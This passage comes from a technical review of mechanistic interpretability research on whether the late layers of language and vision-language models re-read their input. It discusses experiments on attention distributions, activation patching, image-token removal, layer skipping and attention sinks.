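Here $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the shares of attention that image token $j$ receives in the two layers, and $d$ is the number of image tokens. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It decreased with depth in all the models and stayed low for several layers. It then rose again at layer 29 in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-Next, but not in the two Qwen models. Song and colleagues interpret the rise as a reactivation of the image.

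But the distance compares how attention is distributed among the image tokens, not how much attention the image receives in total. For example, if an image has three tokens and the final layer divides its attention to them as 60%, 30% and 10%, the distance uses only those shares.

| Layer | Attention to the whole image | Division among the three tokens | Distance from the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
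| 28 | 4% | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0 |
| 29 | 1% | 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.46 |

In this invented case, the distance rises sharply while attention to the image falls to a quarter. A layer that gave the image ten times as much attention as the final layer, spread in the same proportions, would have a distance of 0. Using raw weights instead of shares would not solve the problem, because the distance would grow whether the total went up or down. Because the final layer, layer 32, is the reference, a rise at layer 29 means only that the two layers differ, and either could be the unusual one. Song and colleagues find that the final layer often attends strongly to irrelevant parts of the image.

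Total attention to the image shows no late increase. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) measured attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 examples and found that the share of text tokens' attention that went to the image fell tenfold in the first four layers and levelled off at about 4% after layer 18. That figure is an average over heads, so it could hide a single head that attends to the image at layer 29. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by using the strongest head in each layer. For tokens generated while reasoning, attention to the image was still strongest in the intermediate layers and weaker in the last ones.

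A finding called "visual backtracking" seems at first to support the view that late layers go back to the input. *ReTrace* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines "pivots" as the image tokens that receive the most attention from the text (typically the top 10%), and tracks what share of their attention goes to the other image tokens. In shallow layers, the pivots attended mainly to each other. In middle layers, they attended more to the other tokens, including ones that had seemed unimportant, and in deep layers they concentrated on each other again.

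This shift occurs in the middle layers and has reversed by the deep ones, so it is not late re-reading. It also involves attention between input positions, whereas the dispute is about what the answer position receives. When the image comes before the question, as it usually does, the causal mask prevents the question from affecting this attention. The shift may also be less specific than "backtracking" implies. If a tenth of the image tokens are pivots, a pivot that attended evenly to the whole image would give about nine-tenths of its attention to non-pivot tokens.

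Si and colleagues do have evidence that the middle layers benefit from the neglected tokens. They kept 30% of the image tokens and merged the features of the rest into them, either before the first layer or in the middle-layer window. Merging in the middle layers scored 50 points higher on the MME benchmark, where the full Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 2,347. Their finished system merges at layer 8 and discards more tokens at layer 19, so it relies on the image positions containing the necessary information before the late layers.

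### Fact Retrospection in logic problems

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence from text in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave four models short logic problems such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where the answer is "True". The problems cover 11 rules, including De Morgan's laws and double negation. The answer to a one-hop problem follows directly from the stated facts, while a two-hop problem requires working out the value of an intermediate variable first. The models had to answer without writing out any steps.

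Each problem has a corrupted partner with the opposite answer, usually made by changing a fact. In the example, changing B to True makes C false. Chen and colleagues wrote 20,000 such pairs (9,523 one-hop and 10,477 two-hop) and presented each pair in two orders, with the facts before or after the logical expression.

They then used activation patching, inserting vectors from the original run into the corrupted one, at one token and one layer at a time. With $\mathrm{PD}$ for the probability of the original answer minus that of its opposite, the effect is

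$$\mathrm{dPD} = \mathrm{PD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{PD}_{\text{corrupted}}$$

If the corrupted run gives the original answer a probability of 10% and its opposite 90%, $\mathrm{PD}$ is −0.8. If patching changes these to 30% and 70%, $\mathrm{PD}$ becomes −0.4 and $\mathrm{dPD}$ is 0.4.

In the early layers, the largest effects came from the tokens that state the facts' truth values. In later layers, they came from the end of the expression (when the facts came first) and finally from the end of the query. The truth-value tokens still mattered more in the late layers than any other type of token except the end of the query, and they mattered more in two-hop problems than in one-hop ones. Chen and colleagues use the name Fact Retrospection for both this continued influence and an earlier step, in the middle layers, in which the model connects variables with their values.

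To measure the late part, they defined Late Fact Restoration as the average effect of patching a truth-value token in a late layer:

$$\mathrm{LFR} = \frac{1}{|F|\,|S|}\sum_{i\in F}\sum_{l\in S}\mathrm{dPD}_{l,i}$$

$F$ is the set of truth-value positions and $S$ is the set of late layers. Chen and colleagues computed Late Fact Restoration for every combination of rule and number of hops, using 1,000 examples per model and prompt order. They compared it with difficulty, defined as the error rate relative to other rules with the same number of hops. The correlation averaged 0.449 over the eight combinations of model and order (p = 0.0004). They print no values of Late Fact Restoration, and they rescale it in their plot separately for each model and order. The result therefore shows that late use of the facts increases with difficulty, but not how large that use is.

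The positive correlation fits the argument about limited space. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model keeps using the premise tokens when it can't fully compress them into what it passes forward. Another explanation is that harder problems take more layers. If the model needs more layers to work out an intermediate value, every step after that happens in a later layer, including the first use of some facts. This delay would produce the correlation even if the model never read the premises a second time.

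The result is further limited because Chen and colleagues analysed only the pairs in which a model answered both versions correctly, and because they set the late layers to begin at a different depth in Llama.

| Model | Layers counted as late | Both versions correct, facts first | Both versions correct, expression first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25–36 of 36 | 75.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 25–40 of 40 | 76.6% | 52.8% |
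| Llama-3.1-8B | 17–32 of 32 | 38.4% | 37.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 25–32 of 32 | 35.1% | 40.0% |

Random guessing would get both versions right a quarter of the time, so a good part of the Llama and Mistral pools may be lucky answers. The late influence of the facts in two-hop problems is also most visible in these two models. For Llama, "late" covers the whole upper half of the network, so some of the effect may come from layers that would count as middle layers in the other models. Because only correct answers were included, the correlation with rule difficulty covers only prompts on which the model overcame that difficulty.

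All of this is consistent with the finding that some late layers use the facts. Whether those layers return to the facts after a pause is a separate question, which activation patching cannot answer here, just as it could not when Zahedi and colleagues swapped Russia for Japan. The inserted vector affects every later layer that reads from its position, so if layer 30 reads from it, patching would not show whether the layers before it had stopped doing so. Measuring $d(l)$ would reveal such a pause.

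Patching a fact also doesn't show which position reads it. The prompts end with an instruction to answer in one word, and any of its tokens could pass information from the facts to the answer position. Chen and colleagues did find attention heads that connect the query or the expression with the truth-value tokens, mostly in the middle and late layers. In Qwen3-14B with the facts first, replacing the output of the eight most important of these heads with an average lowered $\mathrm{PD}$ by 0.24, while replacing eight heads from outside the groups they had identified raised it by 0.02. They chose the heads by role, not depth, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the late ones. In Llama and Mistral, the difference between these heads and others was much less clear.

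Chen and colleagues call the late effect "sustained" access. The term accurately describes what they measured, and it doesn't imply that the model stopped using the facts and then started again.

### Longer answers

Most of the image questions above can be answered in a word or two. Problems in which a model writes out its reasoning give stronger evidence for late reading. *Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* tested two models on such problems. Each model processed the image and question normally and produced the first token of its answer. After that, the researchers blocked the generated tokens from attending to the image in the upper layers (17 to 32 in Qwen3.5-4B and 21 to 36 in Qwen3-VL-4B). They chose these ranges because neither model needs the image in those layers for short answers. The table gives accuracy in percent on 100 problems of each type.

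| Type of problem | Qwen3.5-4B, intact | Qwen3.5-4B, upper layers blocked | Qwen3-VL-4B, intact | Qwen3-VL-4B, upper layers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 76 | 57 | 72 | 55 |
| Logical reasoning | 70 | 56 | 73 | 64 |
| Science | 47 | 49 | 38 | 39 |

One question asked for the difference between two car fares in a table of ferry prices. The intact model found $7 and $5 and answered $2. With the upper layers blocked, it wrote the same first 31 tokens and then took $3 and $2 from the bicycle column.

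The experiment leaves the image vectors intact, so it avoids the problem with zeroing. It also supports the argument that the positions after the image cannot hold every detail. The researchers asked Qwen3-VL-4B for four facts that its reasoning had relied on, such as a table entry or a marked length, and let the new question attend only to the text positions of the original prompt. The model got all four wrong, but it got all four right when the question could also attend to the image. Four questions are a small sample.

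The upper layers therefore take information from the image that the text positions lack. This fits a late first reading better than re-reading. Each generated token starts with its own vector, and the experiment did not test whether that token had already read the same part of the image in its lower layers, or whether a pause followed. The experiment also does not show that the last third of the layers was responsible, because the blocked range began halfway up in one model and slightly higher in the other. Fan and colleagues blocked a narrower range in LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing the image from layers 26 to 32 during generation. The model's score on MM-Vet, a benchmark that requires details from the image while the model writes its answer, changed from 31.2 to 31.1. Removing the image from layers 9 to 15 instead lowered the score to 28.3.

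## The view that late layers only process what was gathered earlier

When Fan and colleagues removed the image from layers 26 to 32 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, its written answers barely got worse. A simple explanation is that the text positions already held what the model needed from the image, and the remaining layers only had to turn this into words. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz first stated this view in full in 2024. They propose that a model first gathers information from earlier tokens and then processes it internally, relying much less on those tokens.

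### Why there may be little left to read

In a 32-layer model, information that layer 8 adds to the vector at "Italy" can reach the answer position through attention in any of the 24 later layers. Information added by layer 30 has only two layers in which to do so, and information added by layer 32 has none, because each head reads the vectors produced by the layer below it. Every addition also affects the model's prediction of the token after "Italy", which training scores too. With depth, the training incentive to make the vector useful to later positions weakens, while the incentive to improve its own prediction stays the same. Near the top, the vector at "Italy" should therefore contain mostly information for predicting the next token.

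Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested part of this argument on Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer at a time, only at positions up to a randomly chosen point in the text, and measured the change at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on those later positions, except for a few layers at the top. Later tokens evidently make little use of what the second half computes at earlier ones.

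The late layers could still use what the first half added to the residual stream, since it stays there unless a later layer cancels it. However, models rescale each vector to a standard size before attention, so an old component shrinks as the rest of the vector grows. If the component for the country has length 10 and the whole vector grows from length 20 to 80, the component's size after rescaling falls to a quarter of what it was. Csordás and colleagues found that the vectors in Llama-3.1-70B grow rapidly with depth. A late head could compensate with larger weights, but most training recipes penalise those.

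Cancellation seems to happen in the earlier layers. Csordás and colleagues compared the direction of each layer's output with the direction of the vector it is added to. In much of the first half, the two pointed in partly opposite directions, which suggests that these layers were erasing something. From about the middle onward, they pointed the same way, which suggests that these layers were strengthening what was already there. The comparison is coarse, since a layer that erases one feature and writes another may look neutral.

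In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence that meaning becomes harder to read from a word's own position. They trained linear probes on the vectors at a word such as "bank" to judge whether it has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle of the model and then fell. A linear probe can miss information stored in another form, so the fall does not prove that the meaning is gone. The theoretical argument is a reason to expect less late reading, but only an intervention on the late layers can establish whether it occurs.

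### Scrambling, freezing and swapping the earlier tokens

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz intervened in four models without retraining them. Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, which have 32 layers each, named the capitals of 194 countries, answered 1,000 questions from SQuAD (where the answer is a stretch of a given paragraph) and summarised 100 news articles. These models did very poorly at arithmetic, so Llemma-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, added and subtracted single digits instead, in 110 problems with two terms and 1,210 with three.

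Each intervention began at a chosen layer. To add noise, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the vectors at all earlier positions with either random vectors of the same magnitude or the original numbers in shuffled order, then let the later layers run. To freeze the earlier positions, they copied the vectors at those positions unchanged into every later layer. In the swap, they replaced only the vectors for "Italy" with the vectors for "France" from another prompt. They also skipped the attention part of every layer from the chosen one onward, leaving only the feed-forward parts.

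The models still answered "Rome" after a swap in the top third of the layers, but answered "Paris" after an earlier swap. The change came at a similar depth to the one Zahedi and colleagues found with Russia and Japan, which was at layer 22 of 34. After a swap at one word, the answer position could still have collected the country from a relay token. Noise rules this out because it replaces the vectors of the relay tokens too.

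The table shows where each model began to match its normal score.

| Task | Model | Frozen vectors | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Yi-6B | Last 50% of layers | Last 30% |
| Arithmetic | Llemma-7B | Last 50% | Last 10% |
| SQuAD | Llama2-7B | From layer 18–20 | From layer 25–27 |
| SQuAD | Yi-6B | From layer 25 | Never fully |
| SQuAD | Mistral-7B | From layer 30 | Never |
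| Summaries | Llama2-7B | Last 30% | Never |
| Summaries | Mistral-7B | Close, but never fully | Never |
| Summaries | Yi-6B | Top layers | Top layers |

(For Yi-6B on summaries, the table follows the text of the paper. A figure caption in the same paper has no model withstanding noise on that task.)

On capitals, SQuAD and summaries, skipping attention had about the same effect as shuffling. On arithmetic, it reduced Llemma to chance accuracy no matter which layer the skipping started from.

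The capitals result is strong evidence for the view. With random vectors at every earlier position, the last 30% of the layers could get no information about the input from those positions. The models still named the right capital, so the answer position must already have held enough information to produce it. Exact-match accuracy would miss late reading only if it increased the margin of "Rome" over other answers without changing the model's answer.

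The results for frozen vectors look more impressive but are weaker evidence. Freezing leaves the content of the input in place and only stops later layers from developing it further. If layer 29 normally re-reads "Italy", it could still read the country there with the vectors frozen at layer 16, perhaps more easily than usual if the later vectors drift towards predicting the question mark. A model could therefore re-read its input in every late layer and still pass this test. The test does support the first half of the theoretical argument, that late processing at the input positions contributes little to the answer.

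Late reading might occur in the layers where a model tolerates freezing but not noise. Llemma tolerated freezing from layer 16 but tolerated noise only in roughly the last three layers. In the layers between, its answer position apparently still used information that the earlier tokens had held since layer 16. Yi-6B on SQuAD and Llama2-7B on summaries show a similar gap between freezing and noise. The experiment did not measure what the answer position had already collected, so it does not establish whether any of this is re-reading.

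Random vectors, like zeroed image vectors, can do harm even when the model reads nothing from the earlier tokens, because their keys still attract some attention and their values then enter the answer position's vector. The noise also overwrites the attention sink at the first token. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites substantial losses when a model trained with an opening marker has to run without it. When the model is writing a summary, the noise also replaces the vectors of the words it has just written. A model that still works despite the noise needs nothing more from the earlier tokens, but a failure may only mean that the noise disturbed the model. Mistral's failure on SQuAD is harder to explain this way, because Mistral also needed the earlier tokens' vectors to keep developing until layer 30.

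### Opposite results in arithmetic

Llemma's collapse without attention suggests that arithmetic needs the earlier tokens in every layer. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz offer this explanation, since every digit matters to a sum. But Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found almost the opposite in Llama-3-8B, another 32-layer model.

Yan used prompts such as "Calculate: 214+305 = ", whose answers are each a single token. The first experiment copied vectors from a source problem into another problem. When Yan copied all positions except the last after any layer up to 16, the model gave the source problem's sum about 99% of the time. Copying the last position at those depths never transferred the sum. From layer 17 onward the pattern reversed, and only copying the last position transferred it. The information that determined the answer therefore reached the last position in layer 17.

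Yan then removed the attention output from a chosen layer and every layer above it. Accuracy stayed at 99.9% or higher without attention in layers 18 to 32, but fell to about zero when layer 17 lost its attention too. (The paper's text gives layer 17 as the first layer from which attention can safely be removed, but the accuracy figures and the copying experiment both indicate layer 18.) Llama-3-8B can therefore do three-digit addition without re-reading the numbers in its top 15 layers.

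| | Ben-Artzy and Schwartz | Yan |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| Problems | Two or three single digits | Two numbers of up to three digits |
| Answer | One digit | One token, from 200 to 999 |
| Accuracy of the intact model | About 80% with two terms, 50% with three | About 99% |
| Problems used in the attention test | Whole set | Only those the intact model solved |
| Normalisation before attention | Skipped | Kept |
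| Positions without attention | Not specified | All |

Several of these differences cannot explain the conflict. In models of this design, the normalisation before attention feeds only the attention part, so skipping it has no effect once attention is removed. Removing attention at the other positions as well does not change a one-token answer if the answer position can no longer read from them in any remaining layer. The answers are equally short in both studies, so errors that build up over a long output do not explain the conflict either.

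Llemma's response to noise is a better clue. In the last 10% of the layers, random vectors at the earlier positions left its accuracy close to normal, so those layers did not need to read the digits. Skipping attention in the same layers reduced accuracy to chance, so Llemma must have lost something other than access to the input. Under noise, the answer position could still attend to itself, and attention still added an output of roughly the usual size. Skipping attention removed both. *Hopscotch* (2025), a method for leaving out attention blocks, rescales the outputs of the remaining blocks for a related reason. Without the rescaling, the model's internal vectors deviate much further from normal.

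The two models may really differ in the layers below that, where Llemma is sensitive to noise. Llama-3-8B finishes reading in layer 17, whereas Llemma seems to continue for about another ten layers. Part of the difference could come from confidence, because Llemma gets a fifth of its one-digit sums wrong. Many of its correct answers probably score only slightly higher than the alternatives, so a small disturbance could overturn them. Yan tested only problems that a far more accurate model had already solved. Running Yan's ablation on Llemma, with the same filter, would separate a difference in reading from a difference in robustness.

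Yan warns that the boundary might move with longer numbers, other operations or multi-token answers, where each new token has to collect information again. The finding also comes from a single model.

### What the late layers contribute

If late layers do not fetch anything new, they must be doing something else that is worth their cost. Csordás and colleagues examined this by skipping a layer of Llama-3.1-70B at all positions and measuring how much the output of each later layer changed, on ten problems from GSM8K. If $c_l = a^l + m^l$ is what layer $l$ normally adds to the stream and $\bar{c}_l$ is what it adds when layer $s$ is missing, the measure is

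$$\frac{\lVert c_l - \bar{c}_l \rVert}{\lVert c_l \rVert}, \qquad l > s$$

A value of 0 means that layer $l$ does not depend on layer $s$. Csordás and colleagues took the maximum over tokens and problems so that rare dependences would still show up. Layers in the first half strongly affected the layers above them, while layers in the second half had only weak effects on later ones. But skipping a layer in the second half changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping an earlier one. They conclude that the late layers make important but mostly independent adjustments to the prediction.

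This independence counts against some versions of re-reading. If layer 29 retrieved a missing detail from the input and the layers above it used that detail, removing layer 29 should change what those layers compute. The independence counts less against a version in which each late layer reads something and writes it straight into the prediction. To test for reading itself, Csordás and colleagues replaced the vector at one position after one layer with an average vector and measured how much the answer's probabilities changed. In arithmetic problems, replacing the vector at any prompt token affected the answer until about the middle of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, and had hardly any effect after that. The result was less clear for questions that combine two facts, though replacements in the second half again had little effect. Because they replaced only one position at a time, another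 token could have supplied a copy of the erased information.

The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers. In the 32-billion-parameter version, which has 64 layers, the early layers worked largely without information from previous tokens. The model began to combine that information only around layer 40, just before the last third of its layers, and a single layer moved most of it. The last few layers of the Llama models, where a review layer would sit, are an exception because they add more to the residual stream than the layers just below them.

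Csordás and colleagues also checked whether harder problems draw on later layers. They averaged the layer numbers, weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens, for problems from five difficulty levels of the MATH benchmark and for factual questions with different numbers of steps. The average did not rise with difficulty in either set. Chen and colleagues had found a correlation between the difficulty of logic problems and the late influence of the stated facts, and this result weakens one explanation for it, that harder problems delay every step. Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B, but with different problems and measures, and Csordás and colleagues had only 20 examples per level.

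Lad and colleagues describe the late work in more detail. They deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and the altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. The first layer was indispensable, the last was often sensitive, and the middle was robust. From these results and from measurements on three further model families, they propose four overlapping stages:

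| Stage | What the model does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention concentrates on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds up meaning from context | Probes for word meaning improve |
| Prediction ensembling | Converts these features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features and candidates that no longer help | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common |

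The neurons behind the last two stages are in the feed-forward parts, which cannot read from other positions. Neurons that promote tokens are most common at about 85% of the depth, and those that suppress tokens predominate near the end. This fits the consolidation view well. However, deleting a whole layer removes both its attention and its feed-forward part, so the deletions do not show which mattered. Lad and colleagues also found that attention becomes less concentrated on nearby tokens with depth. Late heads may therefore be attending to tokens further back in the text, or to an attention sink at its beginning.

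In one example of consolidation, Fan and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B for the text in a picture of a shop sign reading "Luxmi Jewellers". At layer 25 of 32, the logit lens ranked "Lux" first. By the last layer, "The" had replaced it because the model was about to write a full sentence. The late layers changed the next token, but the change was grammatical and did not require reading the sign again.

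In Llama-3-8B, Yan changed single digits of a sum by editing the vector at the answer position after layer 17. To turn 423 into 453, Yan subtracted the direction for a 2 in the tens place and added the one for a 5. These directions worked on sums with a different hundreds digit only if Yan first rotated them to fit that digit. Similar directions for the sum of the ones digits also depended more on context in later layers. Their average similarity across contexts, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.94 at layer 17 to 0.41 at layer 28. The late layers were evidently still reorganising the digits long after the answer position no longer depended on the numbers in the prompt.

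### Removing the image from the deep layers

Vision-language models offer a practical test, because an image takes up hundreds of positions that engineers would like to discard as early as possible. In *Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) removed all image tokens halfway through LLaVA-1.5-7B and compared its scores on the MME benchmark with and without the removal.

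| What the model received | MME score |
|---|---|
| Image in all 32 layers | 1866.10 |
| Image in the first 16 layers only | 1872.43 |
| Blank white image in the first 16 layers only | 845.39 |
| No image | 970.89 |

The blank image, used as a control, did more harm than having no image at all, so the first 16 layers had already passed its misleading content to the text. The result also holds beyond the LLaVA family. InternVL2-4B scored 2081.02 without the image in the second half of its 32 layers and 2073.49 with it. Qwen2-VL-2B rose from 1880.74 to 1888.43 when the image was removed after about two thirds of its 28 layers. Scores fell slightly on questions about position, posters and printed text, and Qwen2-VL-2B fell from 71.90 to 70.03 on MMBench, a general test of image understanding.

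Late layers can still read image content after the image tokens are removed, because the question's tokens can carry it. Lin and colleagues call this transfer "information migration". When they also tried removing the same number of tokens at random, including text tokens, the MME score collapsed to 139.42. This suggests that the second half of the model still needs the text positions, although random removal can also delete the attention sink at the beginning, which could itself lower the score. Image removal therefore supports the claim that late layers do not need the image positions, but not the stronger claim that the answer position has already gathered everything.

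The layer at which the image can be discarded without much loss varies. Fan and colleagues lost almost three points on GQA by discarding it from layer 20 of the same LLaVA model, while Lin and colleagues lost nothing on MME by discarding it from layer 16. *Accelerating Multimodal Large Language Models via Dynamic Visual-Token Exit and Empirical Findings* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) helps to reconcile these results. Removing the image at layer 24 lowered GQA accuracy by only 0.5% in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and 0.6% in the 13-billion-parameter version. The best layer for removing it was 16 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and 25 on TextVQA, where the model has to read text in the picture.

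Wu and colleagues reached this conclusion even though their attention maps seemed to contradict it. In their models, attention from text to image fell after the first layers, rose again later and fluctuated until the end. They call this last stage "multimodal reasoning". But removing the image during this stage reduced performance so little that most of the late attention cannot have carried anything necessary for the answer.

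They also trained small networks to choose the exit layer for each question. On SEED, another image benchmark, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept its accuracy of 58.6% with 45.7% less computation. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not there, accuracy fell from 85.9% to 81.6%. This loss does not by itself indicate that the last third of the layers was needed, because the networks sometimes discarded the image too early (after about 16 layers on average on GQA).

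Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Mini*, removed the image from four layers of LLaVA-1.5 at a time. Removing it from the earliest layers destroyed the model's visual understanding, which they interpret as evidence that text tokens absorb the image there. Removing it from one of the highest blocks had little effect on GQA and MMBench scores. These blocks include layers 29 to 32, which contain the review layer that Song and colleagues report for this model.

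A control by Fan and colleagues casts doubt on that interpretation. When they blocked attention from text to image in layers 1 and 2, GQA accuracy fell from 61.95% to 57.41%. When they instead moved all of that attention onto one randomly chosen image token, accuracy was 61.98%. The text tokens needed a target for their attention, and one image token worked as well as all 576. In layers 9 to 15, the image content did matter. Hiding the 10% of image tokens that received the most attention lowered accuracy to 54.09%, while hiding the 10% that received the least left it at 61.93%. LLaVA-1.5 therefore seems to first read the image's content in its middle layers. Anyone who takes the early drop in accuracy as evidence of a first reading could mistake the reading in the middle layers for a second one.

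Zhang and colleagues then built a model, LLaVA-Mini, around early absorption. It passes the image and the question through four extra transformer blocks, keeps the enriched text tokens, and compresses the image from 576 tokens to one before the language model begins. It averaged 57.9% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 56.3% for LLaVA-1.5. With the single image token but without the extra blocks, accuracy on GQA was 54.2% instead of 60.9%. This shows that a language model can work with almost no image positions if the text tokens already carry the image's content. But the language model was retrained for this purpose, so the result is weaker evidence about what an ordinary model does.

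### Removing late attention to save computation

Research on making language models smaller also gives this view some support. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* summarises several studies in which higher layers were easier to remove than lower ones, and attributes part of this to heads that attend to the beginning-of-sequence token and contribute little. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) ranked the attention layers of Mistral-7B by how dispensable they were, and later layers tended to rank higher. *Hopscotch* skipped up to seven attention blocks in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with an average loss of less than 3%, but it learned which blocks to skip, so they were not necessarily late ones.

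*Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) tests whether attention adds new information. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict an attention layer's output from the vector at the same position just before that layer. On a scale where 1 means fully predictable, GPT-2 scored 0.84 and GPT-2 Medium 0.92. If attention only repeats what the position already holds, re-reading the input is of little use. But the scores were highest in the middle layers, at 0.97 to 0.99, and larger models do much of their necessary reading in those layers. The small part that the probe cannot predict may be what matters, so high predictability in a late layer would not rule out useful re-reading.

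For larger models, the evidence comes mainly from removing whole layers. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) removed single layers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, which have 80 layers each. Removing one of the first few raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, above 10,000. Csordás and colleagues found that late layers only weakly influence future tokens in Llama-3.1-405B, as in the smaller Llama models. They also cite work in which removing half of a model's layers barely changed its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but did affect its performance on mathematics. None of these experiments separates the effect of attention from that of the feed-forward part.

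How much the late layers matter may also depend on the task and the model's design. Attention was harder to remove from models that turn a text into a single vector for search than from models that generate text, probably because the vector has to represent the whole document and not only the next token. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* introduces a design called Keel, which, like the original transformer, rescales the residual stream itself after each addition. Today's usual design rescales only the copy that each part reads, so the stream keeps growing. In Keel, removing a layer did more damage the deeper the layer was.

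## The view that late layers read selectively, depending on the task

Suppose a prompt tells a story about Bob, a vet in Paris, and then asks which city it takes place in. The model can't select "Paris" at the answer position until that position represents the request for a city, and forming that representation takes several layers. This suggests a third view, that late layers do read the input, but mainly to retrieve an item the model couldn't identify earlier.

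Such a fetch brings in new information, so it is more than consolidation. The answer position may have taken nothing from "Paris" before, so under the working definition the fetch would usually be a late first reading, like profile B, rather than a re-reading. The view also predicts that the depth at which a model reads will change with the task.

If heads read only when there is something to fetch, they need a way to do nothing the rest of the time, and attention sinks provide one.

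### How an attention sink turns a head off

The softmax makes a head's attention weights add to one, so the head must attend to something even when nothing in the prompt matches its query. In most trained models, much of the weight then goes to the start-of-text marker. The value vector there is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

The invented three-token example from earlier can show this if we add an opening marker with the value (0, 0) to the prompt. "Capital" and "Italy" keep their scores of 1 and 3 throughout.

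| State of the head at "?" | Score of the marker | Score of "?" | Weight on the marker | Weight on "Italy" | Weight on "?" | Weighted sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink active | 8 | 0 | 0.992 | 0.007 | 0.000 | (0.001, 0.014) |
| Sink faded, head reads "Italy" | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.810 | 0.040 | (0.150, 1.660) |
| Sink faded, head reads its own position | 0 | 8 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.992 | (0.993, 1.005) |

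When the sink fades, the head can attend to other tokens again, but that alone doesn't determine which ones. In the last row, the head is fully active but still takes almost nothing from "Italy".

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, trace the sink to a "massive activation". In an early layer, the feed-forward part adds a very large vector at the opening marker, which increases the length of the marker's own vector by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They tested this in Llama-3-8B by removing the first layer's feed-forward output only at that position. Normally, 85% to 100% of the heads in a layer gave the marker at least 30% of their attention, averaged over all positions. After the removal, none did. The strength of the link varies between models, and in some the sinks survived the same kind of removal.

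Each attention head in OpenAI's gpt-oss models learns an extra score that absorbs attention weight without pointing to any token, which lets the head effectively switch off. The models still develop attention sinks at the opening marker in their middle layers.

### Mix, compress, refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues based their account of the whole stack, called Mix-Compress-Refine, on the rise and fall of the massive activation. The layer numbers below are their percentages converted for a 32-layer model.

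| Phase | Share of depth | Layers of 32 | Where attention goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 0–20% | 1–6 | Broadly over the earlier tokens |
| Compression | 20–85% | 7–27 | Largely to the sink |
| Refinement | 85–100% | 28–32 | Sharply to a few positions, often nearby ones |

The move into the last phase is gradual. From about 40% to 60% of the depth, the vectors of ordinary tokens start to grow, while the marker's vector stays level or shrinks. The ratio of the marker's vector length to theirs falls from over 1,000 to under 10, and the heads attend less to the sink. In several models, the logit lens's predictions of ordinary text improved fastest in these last layers.

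This appears to be the profile that re-reading requires, with broad reading early, a long pause, and renewed attention just before the output. The review layer that Song and colleagues report, layer 29 of 32, would fall in the refinement phase. But the freed attention seems to go mostly to nearby tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found some late heads that attend to their own position, and so bring in no information from other tokens, and others that attend to the token just before. Such heads were especially common in models with rotary position embeddings, which most current models use. These embeddings encode word order by rotating queries and keys through an angle that depends on position. Of the six models they compared in detail, only Bloom, which lacks rotary embeddings, returned to broad mixing near the final layers.

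They also suggest that some sharp late heads pick out a few task-relevant tokens, which would be selective reading. Their main measure, the entropy of the attention weights, can't confirm or exclude this. Entropy is high when a head spreads its attention and low when it concentrates it, whichever tokens it attends to. A head that attends only to "Italy" ten tokens back scores as low as one that attends only to the current token.

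The averages also make the pause look more complete than it is. A head could attend to the marker from 99 positions of a 100-token prompt and to "Italy" from the last one. Its average attention to the marker would be 0.99, so it would count as a sink, yet it would deliver the one word the answer needs. In Yan's addition experiment, the sum reached the answer position of Llama-3-8B at layer 17 of 32, so essential reading took place during the supposed pause. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared prompts drawn from 20,000 web texts, the strength of the sinks in the middle and last layers varied with the prompt, whereas the early mixing hardly did. Many of these heads therefore seem to be dormant rather than useless, and become active when a prompt contains something they respond to.

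The word "compression" can also mislead. Let $M$ be the squared length of the marker's vector, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the other vectors, and $c = M/R$. Let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others align with the marker. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the share $p_1$ of the total squared length that lies along one direction satisfies

$$p_1 \ge \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}$$

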